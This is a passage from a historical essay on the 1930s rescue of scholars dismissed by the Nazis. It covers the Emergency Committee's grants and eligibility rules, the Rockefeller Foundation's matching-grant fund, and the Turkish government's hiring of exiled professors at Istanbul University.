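The institution-first rule therefore worked best for subjects with someone like Veblen, who corresponded widely and whose judgment other departments trusted. Adler complained to Duggan that rescue plans were overlooking scholars of Jewish philosophy and Semitic languages, who were among the first the Nazis dismissed and had the hardest time finding new work. Few American universities taught those subjects, so few could have asked for these scholars.

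One objection to the Committee was that it would saddle universities with people they did not want. In January 1934 the political scientist Carl Friedrich told The Harvard Crimson why Harvard had not taken its share of the exiles. *Harvard Preferred Hiring Its Own Faculty, Not Paid by Government* reports him saying that Harvard would rather choose and pay its own professors than accept the free services of men "whom it may not want". The complaint is odd, because the Committee gave grants to hosts for people they had agreed to take. Perhaps Friedrich misunderstood the arrangement, or perhaps the Committee pressed universities harder than the rule suggests.

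### Honorary chairs

On 27 May 1933 the Committee wrote to the presidents of American universities, offering to help them create "honorary chairs" for displaced professors. The chairs would last two or three years and be paid for entirely with outside money. The Committee acknowledged that the Depression had left universities with little to spend, and pointed out that world-class scholars in every field had suddenly become available.

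The chairs were honorary so that nobody could say a refugee had taken a job from an unemployed American, since the posts would not have existed without the Committee. A separate committee for refugee physicians used the same argument. The New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Physicians and Medical Scientists* (2011) quotes a letter of January 1934 from Bernard Sachs to the banker Felix Warburg, a possible donor. Sachs promised to place physicians only in new full-time research positions, and to pay their small stipends with money that the host institutions could not otherwise have had.

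It is not clear how many young Americans resented the refugees. Siegmund-Schultze found that senior mathematicians voiced the worry about jobs more clearly than the younger ones whose jobs were supposedly at risk. But in April 1935 Courant, who had moved to New York University, advised the Council not to send the mathematician Fritz John to the United States yet, because he believed younger academics were increasingly resisting immigrants who might take jobs.

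University administrators worried about how hiring displaced scholars would affect their existing faculty. The chancellor of New York University was pleased with Courant but wrote in 1935 that he could not add a second displaced scholar "without hurting the morale among the other men". Roland Richardson, the secretary of the American Mathematical Society, argued in December 1933 that more American professors had lost their posts in the Depression than the Nazis had dismissed in Germany. He apparently got this claim from the Committee. Siegmund-Schultze notes that later data cast doubt on it, though Epstein's figure of more than 2,000 American professors out of work would support it.

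The honorary chair reassured Americans because it was not a regular job, but after two or three years the scholar would need a regular job and have to compete with Americans for it. The founders had expected the German crisis to pass, which would have allowed many of the scholars to go home. The first appointments were due to run out in 1935 or 1936, when universities were still short of money. In March 1935 Courant wrote to a colleague in Germany that several of the foreigners then in the United States might have to leave.

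### Who was eligible

The Committee restricted its help to people who had been professors or Privatdozenten at foreign universities. When it supported Hans Fried, a Viennese schoolteacher who had published five papers in good mathematics journals, Duggan called this an exception. He wrote in 1941 that the Committee had declined to consider any more applicants who had not held one of those ranks. In 1936 the assistant secretary, John Whyte, recommended to Veblen a young mathematician who had just received a doctorate in Berlin, Olaf Helmer-Hirschberg, but admitted that he was not a displaced scholar "in our restricted use of that term".

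*Rescue and Flight* explains that the Committee helped only professors from accredited universities, so it could not pay for Ismar Elbogen, who had led the Hochschule, Berlin's liberal rabbinical college, for decades. Four American seminaries wanted him and had to raise $4,000 a year themselves. He reached New York in the autumn of 1938. A willing host was necessary for a grant but did not guarantee one, even for Elbogen, who had more sponsors than almost anyone.

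Sources disagree about how age affected a displaced scholar's chances. Laurel Leff, who studied these hiring decisions, told Inside Higher Ed that universities avoided young scholars because they had not yet made their names and might compete with Americans. They also avoided older ones, who had fewer working years left and would need pensions. Siegmund-Schultze writes that the relief organizations gave priority to younger people. Part of the disagreement may come from whom each author has in mind, since "younger" could mean a professor of forty as opposed to one near retirement.

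The mathematicians who received grants fit that reading fairly well. Siegmund-Schultze's book gives birth years for ten of them, probably the better-known ones. In 1933 they were between 32 and 55, with an average age of 43, so none of the ten was just starting out. Older scholars could still receive grants, though. Max Dehn, one of the ten, was still in Oslo in the spring of 1939, so he must have been at least 60 when he got his American grant.

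Scholars also had to be able to teach. The archive's grant files include references, interview reports, and American officials' ratings of applicants' teaching and personality. According to *Rescue and Flight*, poor English was a frequent reason for rejection. American classrooms were also less formal than German lecture halls, and older professors had little time to adjust.

### What a grant paid for

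Most of the Committee's money came from foundations, with some from individuals. The Rockefeller Foundation often shared the cost of a scholar's salary. Epstein reports that the Committee spent $800,000 between 1934 and 1945, but Witherell's book gives $1.4 million for Rockefeller grants to the Committee alone. The Committee could hardly have received that much from one donor and spent only $800,000, so the two figures can't both be right. The larger one may include Rockefeller money that went straight to universities.

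If the $800,000 figure is correct, the Committee spent an average of about $2,400 on each person it supported, including its office costs. This was less than one year's salary for most of them. Alvin Johnson, the director of the New School for Social Research, wrote in 1940 that US consuls would not grant a non-quota visa for a salary below $2,500 a year. If another funder had matched the Committee's average, the total would have covered that salary for nearly two years, close to the shorter of the two terms the Committee had proposed in 1933.

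Siegmund-Schultze found that these salaries were usually the minimum that immigration rules allowed, far below what American professors earned. The mathematician Hilda Geiringer got $2,300 a year at Bryn Mawr, a women's college in Pennsylvania. At the other extreme, the Institute for Advanced Study paid Albert Einstein $15,000. Low pay made the offer attractive to universities, but some that got a distinguished researcher so cheaply had little reason to hurry towards a normal appointment.

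Host institutions sometimes raised part of the money themselves. In 1933, 125 members of Columbia's faculty gave almost $4,000 for temporary fellowships, according to Literary Hub's *The American Universities That Took in Scholars from Nazi Europe*, an extract from Leff's book. The fund helped support five visiting professors, including the theologian Paul Tillich, but it came to less than $800 each, so Columbia still needed outside help. In October 1940, the staff of Wilson College pledged about $1,000 to host a refugee as a guest faculty member for one year. The college hosted seven scholars over the next five years, including Jean Perrin, a French physicist with a Nobel Prize.

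### What happened when the grant ended

The Committee hoped that hosts would eventually take over the salaries, and it could renew a grant while they decided. In a 1945 letter that Witherell quotes, one scholar told the Committee that it had taken financial responsibility for his post for "the first four crucial years". Siegmund-Schultze found that the relief organizations preferred to renew grants for people with a reasonable chance of a permanent job. This stretched the money further, but it also meant that a scholar could lose a grant because the host was undecided.

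Felix Bernstein's case shows that a university could host a scholar with the Committee's money without committing to keep him. Bernstein, a mathematician from Göttingen, worked at Columbia from 1933 to 1936 with Committee funding. In 1935 Columbia made it clear that it would not keep him, and the Rockefeller Foundation stopped paying its share. In 1952, aged 73, Bernstein asked Columbia for compensation or a pension, arguing that the Committee would not have paid unless the university had held out some prospect of a permanent post. Dunn, who had been both on the Committee and on Columbia's faculty, flatly denied this, and Siegmund-Schultze concluded from the surviving files that Dunn was right.

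Other grants led to permanent posts, though not always at the first host institution. The Jewish Theological Seminary gave Sperber, a visitor there for four years, a permanent position in 1938 at $2,500 a year. Lewy moved between visiting posts in Paris, Baltimore and New York before Hebrew Union College in Cincinnati appointed him permanently in 1936.

The usual totals for the Committee include everyone it supported, without showing how many their hosts kept. As a rough comparison, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that of about 600 refugee scholars who had emigrated to all countries in the early years, more than 400 had found work, roughly 180 of them permanently. Most of the American grants had not yet run out, so these figures are little evidence of what hosts did when they had to pay the whole salary.

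### Walter Kotschnig

The Committee needed reliable information about people in Europe. Its representative there from 1933 to 1935, Elijah Bagster-Collins, built up contact with the Council so that the Committee would learn which displaced scholars wanted to come to America. A more ambitious attempt to connect the organizations depended on Walter Kotschnig, an Austrian political scientist in his early thirties.

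Kotschnig ran the International Student Service, a relief organization in Geneva, and was writing a study of unemployment among graduates. Murrow thought that the League of Nations' new High Commission for Refugees should have an official who did nothing but place academics and other professionals, and he recommended Kotschnig. Kotschnig took the job in the spring of 1934, with the Emergency Committee's financial backing, and set out to build "a really efficient machinery for the permanent placing of intellectuals". According to Malherek, he worked with the Council to keep lists of scholars up to date, circulated them among the committees, negotiated with foundations, and travelled constantly.

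Kotschnig judged that only about half of the roughly 1,200 dismissed scholars were worth placing, and most committee officials seem to have agreed. This reduced the apparent problem to about 600 people, a number that a few private committees could hope to handle. It is unclear what standard he used, or how he could have assessed so many people in dozens of subjects. His estimate predicted placements fairly well, since about half the scholars on the 1936 list had positions abroad by the end of that year. But a scholar whom nobody recommended was unlikely to find a post, so the result does not show that the other half were less able.

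In 1936 the High Commission narrowed its work to the legal problems of refugees, and Kotschnig resigned. He became the joint representative of the Emergency Committee and the Notgemeinschaft, in cooperation with the Council. From January he toured the United States for two months to tell American academics what was happening in Germany and to look for openings. Murrow had complained the year before of the universities' "general indifference" and of a tendency to regard the dismissals as a purely Jewish matter. Kotschnig met some of the same attitudes, and one institution asked him for scholars who were "only remotely Jewish".

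Kotschnig expected Austria to end up under German rule, and in June he announced that he was leaving to become a professor at two women's colleges in Massachusetts, Smith and Mount Holyoke. The committees continued to use him as a go-between. In December Walter Adams asked whether Kotschnig could help get Rockefeller money for the refugee survey Adams had proposed. The letter is in the Academic Assistance Council's *Society for the Protection of Science and Learning* (1936), a file among Kotschnig's papers.

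Kotschnig wrote hundreds more letters for refugees, but in 1939 he told Duggan that he did not know whether he had "placed a single one". Malherek thinks this was too modest, and that the procedures and contacts Kotschnig created made later placements possible, including those of Austrians after the German annexation. This is plausible but hard to test. The Committee's grants still depended on a college wanting a particular scholar, and Kotschnig could supply names and encouragement but could not make a college accept anyone. His lists probably helped most with scholars whom no influential American already knew.

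### From German to foreign scholars

In 1938, as Germany expanded, the Committee opened its program to scholars from every country under Nazi control and replaced "German" in its name with "Foreign". The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's catalogue entry for the Committee's reports, *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*, shows the new name from the 1938 report onwards. The reports listed each scholar with their subject, host institution and length of grant, so donors could see what they had funded.

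The change affected a minority of grants. Of the 335 people the Committee eventually supported, Witherell counts 239 from Germany, 49 from Austria, ten from Italy, nine from Czechoslovakia and eight from France. Malherek writes that 53 Austrians sought the Committee's help, but 53 is probably the number who received help of some kind. If only 53 had applied, the Committee would have supported nearly all of them, which is unlikely given how few people it supported overall.

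From 1940 the Committee was also the central exchange for information and advice on displaced foreign scholars in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation, which began a new emergency program that year, relied on the Committee to help find permanent jobs for the people it brought over, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program*. The astronomer Harlow Shapley joined the Committee's board at about the same time. He had already started a fellowship plan at Harvard for senior refugees, whom universities were reluctant to hire.

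The Committee closed in 1945. One of its subcommittees had looked into pensions for older scholars who would still need support afterwards. At the final meeting, the members gave the records to the New York Public Library on condition that it keep them sealed for 25 years. Until about 1970, anyone studying how the Committee chose scholars had to rely largely on its own publications and on Duggan and Drury's 1948 history.

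### 6,000 appeals, 335 people and 288 grants

Some 6,000 people appealed to the Committee, and it supported 335 of them, or 5.6 percent.

Malherek puts the number of people the Committee aided at 288 instead of 335. The difference comes from fellowships that the Committee added later. Siegmund-Schultze points out that the 335 names in Duggan and Drury's history include 47 "Rosenwald Fellows", which leaves 288. The New York Public Library describes the later fellowships as mainly for artists and writers, while Siegmund-Schultze describes the Rosenwald group as people in the humanities, but the two groups are almost certainly the same. The 288, or 4.8 percent of the appeals, would then be the scholars for whom the Committee made grants to institutions, which makes it the better number for judging the original program.

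Neither percentage is a good estimate of a dismissed professor's chances. The 6,000 included "professional persons" as well as scholars, and many of them can't have met the Committee's definition. The archive has folders for only 1,073 people who did not get grants, and some of these were American correspondents, not refugees. About 24 percent of everyone with a folder received support. That figure is probably too high, because people who wrote once and were obviously ineligible may never have had a folder.

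The Committee's choices also differed from the pattern of dismissals. Witherell's breakdown lists 137 people in the humanities, 110 in the social sciences, 81 in the natural sciences and mathematics, and only seven in medicine. Nearly a third of dismissed scholars were in medicine, but refugee physicians had their own committee, and many states had made it almost impossible for them to practise. The Committee gave natural scientists no priority. Siegmund-Schultze suspects this was partly because so many young American scientists were out of work.

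Mathematics is the only subject in which the people who did not get a grant can be traced. The Committee supported 23 German-speaking mathematicians, all of whom went to the United States except Abraham Fraenkel, whose grant went to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Another 28 have folders but received no grant, and 21 of these reached the United States before 1945. Some had Rockefeller money. Others, such as Salomon Bochner, got a lot of help from the Committee with visas and introductions, which the count of 335 does not include. Hermann Weyl also has a folder, but he was already a well-paid professor at the Institute for Advanced Study.

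Witherell nonetheless lists Bochner and Weyl among the scholars whom the Committee supported in Princeton. Bochner did at least get practical help. Weyl is better described as someone who helped others, since he and Veblen spent years writing to American universities on behalf of colleagues without posts.

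## The Rockefeller Foundation's matching grants, 1933–1939

On 12 May 1933, five weeks after the Civil Service Law, the Rockefeller Foundation set aside its first money for dismissed scholars, under a program called the Special Research Aid Fund for Deposed Scholars. The Council and the Emergency Committee had to raise their funds, but the Foundation had an endowment of about $150 million. It also knew German science well because it had funded much of it.

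### The Foundation and German science

After the First World War the Foundation bought journals and laboratory equipment for German medical schools, and from 1922 it gave fellowships to young researchers who wanted to teach medicine. Fritz Haber advised it in Berlin. A related Rockefeller body, the International Education Board, paid for new institutes at Göttingen, one for mathematics under Richard Courant and one for physics under Max Born. All three men lost or gave up their posts in 1933.

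The Foundation also paid for scientists to train abroad. By 1936 it and its sister organizations had spent about $19 million on fellowships for more than 5,500 people worldwide, according to its *Annual Report 1936*. The Foundation usually required an assurance that the fellow would have a post to return to at home, because it did not want to draw talent away from other countries. The Civil Service Law made that assurance worthless for many Germans. Macrakis (1989), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and German physics under national socialism*, found that some people at the Foundation were angry when the Nazis dismissed assistants it was supporting. After 1933 the Foundation spent more and more time on requests to help refugee scientists, and less on science in Germany.

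But the Rockefeller Foundation kept paying German institutions. In April 1930 it had promised the Kaiser Wilhelm Society $655,000 for two institutes in Berlin, one for cell physiology and one for physics. The cell physiology institute was finished by 1931. The physics institute was delayed, partly because Max Planck hoped to recruit James Franck to run it, and it still had no building when Hitler took power. According to Macrakis, the Foundation's officers wanted to drop the project, but its executive committee and lawyers voted to go ahead, and Planck pressed for the money. The Foundation agreed to go ahead in March 1935. Its *Annual Report 1935* (1935) lists a payment of $360,437 to the two institutes that year, presumably the rest of the pledge.

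That one payment was about two-thirds of what the Foundation granted for dismissed scholars between 1933 and the end of 1936. Macrakis thinks the Foundation paid reluctantly, to keep a promise its trustees had made in a 1930 resolution. It might have been relieved if Planck had failed to meet its conditions. Still, the payment was consistent with its stated policy. A Foundation committee wrote in December 1934 that the "political or economic complexion of nations" did not deter it unless this interfered with the work.

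The humanities division followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 1933 it set aside $30,000 for the new fund and paid about $23,000 to institutions in Dresden, Berlin and Munich under earlier commitments, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933).

### How a grant worked

Scholars could not apply to the fund themselves. A scholar and a university or research institute first had to agree on an appointment, and the Foundation took no part until the institution asked it for money. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938), the Foundation helped only if there was a "practical certainty" that the scholar would get a permanent position, or in exceptional cases a strong possibility. In earlier reports, the standard was a "strong probability", so the requirement may have become stricter, or only the wording may have become firmer.

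When the Foundation approved a grant, it paid the institution rather than the scholar. Its share was typically half the salary, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Most grants ran for one to three years, and the longer ones usually shrank each year so that the host could take over gradually. For example, a hypothetical college hiring a sociologist at $4,000 a year might receive $2,000 in the first year, $1,300 in the second and $700 in the third, and then pay the full salary itself.

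In 1938 the fund made 21 grants totaling $70,040 to 17 institutions, 14 of them in the United States and one each in England, France and Norway. The grants ranged from $450 to $6,000. Eight of the scholars were Austrians, whose country Germany annexed that year. Fourteen of the 21 worked in the social sciences, six in the humanities and one in the natural sciences.

Sometimes the Foundation gave a second grant, either because the host needed longer to find the money or because the scholar was moving to a better post. This seems to have been common by 1937. According to its *Annual Report 1937* (1937), the Foundation made grants for 17 scholars that year, but the number it had helped since 1933 rose only from 151 to 152, so almost all of the 17 must have had a grant before. Many first grants would have been running out at about that time, and some hosts were evidently not ready to pay the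 full salary.

The Foundation could also stop contributing to a scholar's salary, as it did with Felix Bernstein's after Columbia decided not to keep him. This followed from the fund's rules, since the grant could no longer lead to a permanent post.

Charlotte Kellner's Rockefeller grant at Imperial College is harder to reconcile with the rules, because G. P. Thomson had thought her unlikely to get a university post in Britain. Either the officers made an exception or the money came from another Rockefeller program.

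### What the matching rule tested

The matching rule gave the Foundation better evidence that a university wanted a scholar than a letter of recommendation could, since a letter took little effort to write. Half a salary was a serious expense for a university in the Depression, and a dean who offered it had to give up something else. The rule also saved the Foundation's officers from ranking hundreds of scholars in dozens of fields themselves.

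The matching rule only worked if the host was spending its own money. In Bernstein's case the Emergency Committee also contributed, so Columbia risked less than the rule implied. When two outside funders covered most of a salary, the Foundation had to rely on the host's promise to keep the scholar, which it had no obvious way to enforce.

Even when the test worked, it measured demand rather than merit or need. Scholars could not get a grant, however able or desperate they were, if no university wanted them or if a poor college wanted them but could not afford them. The Foundation also declined to pay for Guido Kisch's place at the American Academy for Jewish Research. It was a two-year fellowship in a field with hardly any permanent posts, so it is hard to see how he could have qualified.

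The scholar also had to negotiate the appointment, which was easier for people who already had friends abroad. Many former Rockefeller fellows had spent a year or more in a foreign laboratory, so they had an advantage even without favoritism from the Foundation's officers.

Medicine fared better under the rule than under the Emergency Committee's program, which supported only seven people in medicine in twelve years. Of the 199 scholars the Foundation had helped by the end of 1939, 74 were in the social sciences, 44 in the medical sciences, 43 in the natural sciences and 37 in the humanities, with one unclassified. Medicine's share was 22 percent, still below its share of the dismissed scholars, which was nearly a third. The Foundation probably helped more people in medicine partly because it had a division for the medical sciences and long-standing contacts with laboratories that could employ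 researchers who were not allowed to treat patients.

The Foundation required a practical certainty of permanent employment, but a university that was nearly certain to keep a scholar might have hired them without a grant. The Foundation would presumably have replied that the grants let universities hire sooner. It described them as support for institutions "while they are making adjustments" to their budgets, and a university that could afford a new professor in 1936 often could not have done so in 1933. Three years was a long time for a scholar with no income. Even so, the more strictly the Foundation insisted on permanence, the more of its money went to people whose prospects were already good.

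### The cost per scholar

By the end of 1936 the Foundation had granted $532,181 on behalf of 151 scholars at institutions in 11 countries, an average of $3,524 per scholar. The table continues these figures to the end of the fund. The dollar totals for 1938 and 1939 add each year's grants to the previous total.

| End of year | Scholars helped since 1933 | Total granted | Average per scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
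| 1936 | 151 | $532,181 | $3,524 |
| 1937 | 152 | $566,611 | $3,728 |
| 1938 | 168 | $636,651 | $3,790 |
| 1939 | 199 | $752,661 | $3,782 |

The amounts varied widely, and the average rose in 1937 mainly because second grants added to the cost without adding new recipients. At $2,500 a year, the lowest salary that US consuls would accept for a non-quota visa, the Foundation's half came to $1,250, so the average grant of $3,500 would have lasted nearly three years.

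The $3,500 average covers only part of the cost of placing a scholar. It excludes the host's half, which would bring the total to about $7,000 if the host matched the grant exactly. It also excludes the Foundation's staff time, the family's journey, and anything other committees paid towards the same salary or spent on finding the post. The committees' spending was substantial. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that academic committees in many countries had raised about $1 million in two years, at a time when the Foundation had appropriated $340,000.

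*Saving European Intellectuals*, a short account by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, describes the fund as helping scholars flee with their families, but the Rockefeller Foundation's annual reports mention only contributions to salaries at the new institution. The Roundtable also gives the number of scholars moved by the end of the 1930s as 214. The Foundation's *Annual Report 1939* gives 199, which is the better figure for the decade. The other 15 were probably people the Foundation helped after 1939 outside its 1940 emergency program, since subtracting that program's 89 scholars from the combined total of 303 leaves 214.

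In both 1936 and 1937 the Foundation reported, without giving a number, that the "great majority" of its scholars had found permanent posts. Only about a quarter of all scholars on the 1936 list had permanent posts abroad, a much worse result. But the Foundation had chosen people who were likely to get permanent posts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the grants helped. Its closing account in 1939 was more cautious. It said that in most cases the hosts had given "reasonable assurance" that the positions would become permanent, which does not show that they did.

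### Reputations and relief

The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's records, reports that critics found the Foundation's help for refugee scholars too limited and elitist. The Center's own account partly supports this criticism, since it says the Foundation committed itself to a small group of academics whose work had often benefited from Rockefeller money between the wars. On this view, the Foundation was protecting an earlier investment, and scholars it did not know had much less chance of getting help.

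The Foundation's officers did not really deny that they were selective. In 1938 the Foundation said the program's purpose was to continue "important scientific work" that had been interrupted for political, religious or racial reasons. Raymond Fosdick, its president from 1936, wrote in September 1939 that its role in wartime was to keep "the candle of the intellectual life" burning. He thought this more feasible than trying "to feed a Belgium or a Poland".

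Fosdick was thinking of the First World War, when the Foundation had paid for relief on a large scale. According to a Rockefeller Archive Center history of the Foundation's work in the Second World War, it resolved afterwards never to be a relief organization again and to concentrate on long-term change. It also had a general rule against gifts or loans to individuals. In 1936 it declined 920 applications of all kinds, not counting a large number of requests for personal aid. So nobody can calculate what share of the dismissed scholars who asked the Foundation for help received it, although one can at least attempt this calculation for the Emergency Committee.

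The officers' answer is a reasonable defence of choosing scholars for their work, but it is less convincing on the size of the program. In 1936 the Foundation made a final grant of $2 million to the Oriental Institute in Chicago, which studied the ancient Near East. This was nearly four times what it had granted for dismissed scholars since 1933. The Archive Center argues that immigration quotas kept the Foundation from bringing more people to the United States, but quotas can explain only a little of what happened in the 1930s. The fund dealt with scholars who already had a job offer, and professors with an offer could often get a non-quota visa. It also paid for posts in countries where American quotas did not apply.

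More money might not have helped much under the existing rules, though. In 1937 the Foundation appropriated $50,000 for the fund but allocated only $34,350, while about 800 of the scholars on the 1936 list had no known post abroad. Too few universities that year would pay half a salary and promise a permanent job. To reach many more people, the Foundation would have had to pay a larger share or accept that some scholars would still need support when the grant ended. The second option would have been close to the relief work it had renounced.

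At the end of 1939 the Foundation voted to close the fund, citing the "widespread interruption of academic careers throughout the world". It decided to consider any further cases under its regular programs. Within a year, after the fall of France, it was running a new emergency program.

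## Group placements in Istanbul and at the New School

The Emergency Committee and the Rockefeller Foundation could act only after a university asked for a particular scholar, and most universities asked for very few. In 1933, two hosts wanted many scholars at once. The Turkish government was replacing its university in Istanbul and needed professors in almost every subject, and the New School for Social Research in New York was starting a faculty of exiles.

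### Philipp Schwartz and the Notgemeinschaft

Philipp Schwartz, a professor of pathology at Frankfurt, fled to his in-laws in Zurich in early 1933 after a colleague warned him that the Nazis were about to arrest him. Other professors were arriving in Switzerland to look for work, but Swiss universities had little to offer them. *Forced Knowledge Transfer* (Willert 2026), a study of refugee scholars in Turkey, reports that Schwartz and several others, including the physicist Max Born, set up an advice office that grew into the Notgemeinschaft. Within a few months it had a card index of scholars at risk, including some already detained in Germany.

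The link to Turkey came from a postcard in which Josef Messinger, the cantor of the Jewish community in Bern, told Schwartz about Albert Malche, a Swiss education reformer who was advising the Turkish government on its university. *Philipp Schwartz Der vergessene Retter* (2014), a German article on Schwartz, dates the card to 30 May 1933. Malche's proposals had made little progress, partly because few leading professors wanted to move to a country with so few resources. The dismissals in Germany changed that, and in early July Schwartz went to Turkey to negotiate.

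Schwartz hoped for three posts and secured thirty. His meeting with the education minister, Reşit Galip, lasted seven hours according to *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* (Physics Today, 2018), or nine according to *German-Speaking Academic Émigrés in Turkey of the 1940s* (Tomenendal, Özdemir and Mercan, 2010). Galip compared the agreement to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, when Byzantine scholars left for Italy and, by his account, created the Renaissance there. He said Turkey would now recover that loss. He evidently saw the professors as a gain for his country, so Schwartz was in a much better position than someone asking for charity.

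On 31 July the government closed the old university, the Darülfünun, and the next day it opened Istanbul University. Willert counts 38 foreign and 27 Turkish professors on the new staff. By the end of the year, 42 German academics were working there.

The process took two months from postcard to opening, while the Council needed more than three years to bring Fritz Schulz alone to Oxford. Thirty professors serving full five-year contracts would have had 150 years of paid work between them. Schwartz could get this from one negotiation because Galip's government was filling a whole university, whereas an American dean could usually offer one place in one department. The card index presumably helped too, since Schwartz needed candidates for many chairs at once.

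### Pay and duties

Physics Today reports that most of the first professors had five-year contracts at salaries close to what they had earned in Germany. The Turkish state paid these salaries, so the refugee organizations did not have to raise the money. The state spent 2.4 million Turkish lira on foreign scholars between 1934 and 1938.

Etker (2016), in *Dr.jur. et phil. Erich Auerbach'ın İstanbul Üniversitesi ile Sözleşmeleri*, printed the contracts of Erich Auerbach, a scholar of Romance literature from Marburg who joined Istanbul University in 1936. The first contract ran for five years and paid 450 lira a month after tax, rising to 500 if the university renewed it. Auerbach got 1,750 lira to move his family and belongings to Turkey, and would get the same again if he left at the end of the five years. If he fell ill, his salary would continue for six months. If he died, his widow or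 young children would receive six months' pay, unless the cause was suicide.

In return, Auerbach had to run the university's language school as well as his own department, give free classes for secondary-school teachers, and write a textbook within three years. He promised to do his best to learn Turkish in that time. He could not take part in politics or business, make propaganda for a foreign government, or work for a foreign institution. Etker notes that the 1933 contracts had no comparable ban on political activity, and that some of Auerbach's other terms were specific to his post.

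The government's average spending of 480,000 lira a year would have paid nearly 90 professors at Auerbach's rate. The real number was probably lower, because the first arrivals seem to have earned more. In 1936 the university's rector said that all new contracts were for 450 to 500 lira, to narrow the gap between foreign and Turkish professors. Russell (2013), in *The case of 199 emigré scientists from Germany invited to Turkey, 1933-45*, puts the foreigners' pay at five times that of their Turkish colleagues. That may be right for some early professors, but the gap was smaller elsewhere. In 1938 the director of Istanbul's archaeological museums, Aziz Ogan, complained that the ministry was hiring a German for 280 lira when a German-trained Turkish specialist was earning 150.

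The government wanted the foreigners to train Turkish successors and then leave, so their contracts required them to teach and publish in Turkish after three years, according to Tomenendal and colleagues, but the university did not enforce this strictly. Most professors went on lecturing in German through an interpreter, even those who had learned good Turkish. The surgeon Rudolf Nissen recalled that students politely let their teachers know they preferred the translation. Auerbach apparently never learned Turkish, and he finished his textbook about four years late, but the university kept him. His 1943 contract was stricter about successors, and allowed the ministry to dismiss him at six months' notice if he did not devote himself fully to teaching students and training junior staff.

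Some professors took these duties more seriously. Ernst Hirsch, a commercial lawyer from Frankfurt, lectured and wrote books in Turkish and took Turkish citizenship in 1943. Tomenendal and colleagues interviewed eight people who had studied in Turkey in this period, seven of whom had become professors. The interviewees were a select group, but their careers show that the plan to train successors worked at least in part.

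### Assistants and later arrivals

Full professors could bring their own assistants and technicians to Istanbul, according to We Refugees Archive's *Refuge Istanbul*. This was unusual, since junior researchers had little chance of help from the Council or the Emergency Committee. In Istanbul, a professor's recommendation was enough to get them hired. The physicist Harry Dember, for example, employed his son Alexis, who had a doctorate from Prague.

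The assistants had much less security than the professors. The university did not let them take the qualification needed to become lecturers, so they could neither compete with Turkish colleagues nor advance. Fritz Rudolf Kraus, a young expert on ancient Mesopotamia, came to the Istanbul museums in 1937 on a ten-month contract. He later described foreigners below the rank of professor as secure but very badly paid.

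Kraus got the job through his former teacher Benno Landsberger, who had lost his chair at Leipzig in 1935 and moved to Ankara, where he also found a professorship for another former student, Hans Güterbock. Landsberger negotiated Kraus's contract, persuaded him to sign it, and offered to support him until his first salary arrived. When Kraus ran short of money again in 1940, he borrowed from a fund that Schwartz managed. Refugee History's *Jewish Academic Solidarity in Turkish Exile* explains that the German professors paid into the fund every month, though most did not know who received the money. A scholar on a grant at a small American college had no such group of colleagues nearby.

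Istanbul also suited some professions whose members had trouble finding work elsewhere. Refugee doctors could rarely practise in Britain, but in Istanbul Nissen ran a surgical clinic at the university and Schwartz became head of pathology. American law schools had little use for lawyers trained in Roman law, but Turkey needed them because it had recently adopted legal codes based on European ones.

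### The Turkish professors who lost their posts

When the government closed the Darülfünun, it dismissed 157 teachers, about four times the number of foreign professors who started at the new university. Of those dismissed, 71 were full professors. The closure led to public protests. The Emergency Committee worked hard to avoid the accusation that refugees took other people's jobs, but in Istanbul that accusation would have been fair in many cases.

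The Turkish government regarded the old university as conservative and hostile to the reforms of the president, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and had asked Malche for advice before Hitler came to power, so the refugees did not cause the closure. But Schwartz's offer made it easier to carry out, because the government could now replace the people it dismissed. The Notgemeinschaft, formed in response to the German purge of universities, thus helped the Turkish government carry out similar dismissals, though without the racial laws or later persecution seen in Germany.

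German and Turkish historians still judge the episode differently. Kubaseck and Seufert (2016), in the collection *Deutsche Wissenschaftler im türkischen Exil*, report that German accounts tend to credit the exiles with transforming Turkish universities. Turkish accounts have become more critical. Two essays from the early 1980s, by Mete Tunçay and Haldun Özen, treated the reform as part of an authoritarian tradition in Turkish education and defended some of the dismissed professors. Both authors had lost their own university posts after the 1980 military coup.

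### Dependence on the Turkish government

Professors in Istanbul depended on the Turkish government for their salaries, their jobs and their right to stay. In January 1939 the prime minister, Refik Saydam, said that foreign experts could live in Turkey with their families only as long as their contracts lasted. By then many of the first contracts had expired or were about to, and the war was months away.

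Germany tried to use this dependence. The Foreign Office had at first welcomed the appointments as a way to gain influence in Turkey, and some of the scholars had not had to pay the Reich Flight Tax. In 1939 Herbert Scurla, an official of the German education ministry, came to Turkey and asked the government to replace the exiles with people sent from Germany. The government refused. The same year Britain and France demanded that Turkey dismiss all its German experts, and it gave way in three cases, including that of Ernst Reuter, later mayor of Berlin, who got a university chair instead.

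It is less clear how safe the rest were. Willert writes that the government renewed many contracts in 1939 but let others expire to force people out, especially Jewish refugees. We Refugees Archive describes threats to expel Germans without valid passports, which Atatürk's successor, İsmet İnönü, stopped. It also gives examples of scholars who lost their posts but were able to stay. When Turkey broke off relations with Germany in 1944, it interned Germans who still had German papers, but those the Nazis had stripped of citizenship kept their jobs.

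The greatest danger was a German invasion, which was outside the Turkish government's control. In 1941 German troops came close to the Turkish border, and the authorities were preparing to evacuate Istanbul. An invasion would have trapped nearly all of these scholars together, a risk that a rescue organization could have avoided by spreading them over several countries.

### Isolation and departures

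Most of the foreign professors worked and lived among other German speakers. One professor called Istanbul "the best German university of its time". Tomenendal and colleagues describe a closed community within the university, so placing the professors together also isolated them from their Turkish hosts.

They were also far from the rest of their field. A few months after he reached Ankara, Landsberger wrote of his "despair" at being cut off from colleagues, and he soon drafted an application to Columbia. His subject was also politically sensitive in Turkey, where the state wanted archaeologists to show that the Turks descended from the Sumerians and Hittites. For experimental scientists, the main problem was equipment. Customs officers confiscated 18 boxes of laboratory apparatus from the physicist Arthur von Hippel, who tried to build replacements from what he found in the bazaars. He left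 for Copenhagen in 1934. Dember moved to the United States as soon as he could get a visa, and the astronomer Erwin Finlay Freundlich went to Prague in 1937.

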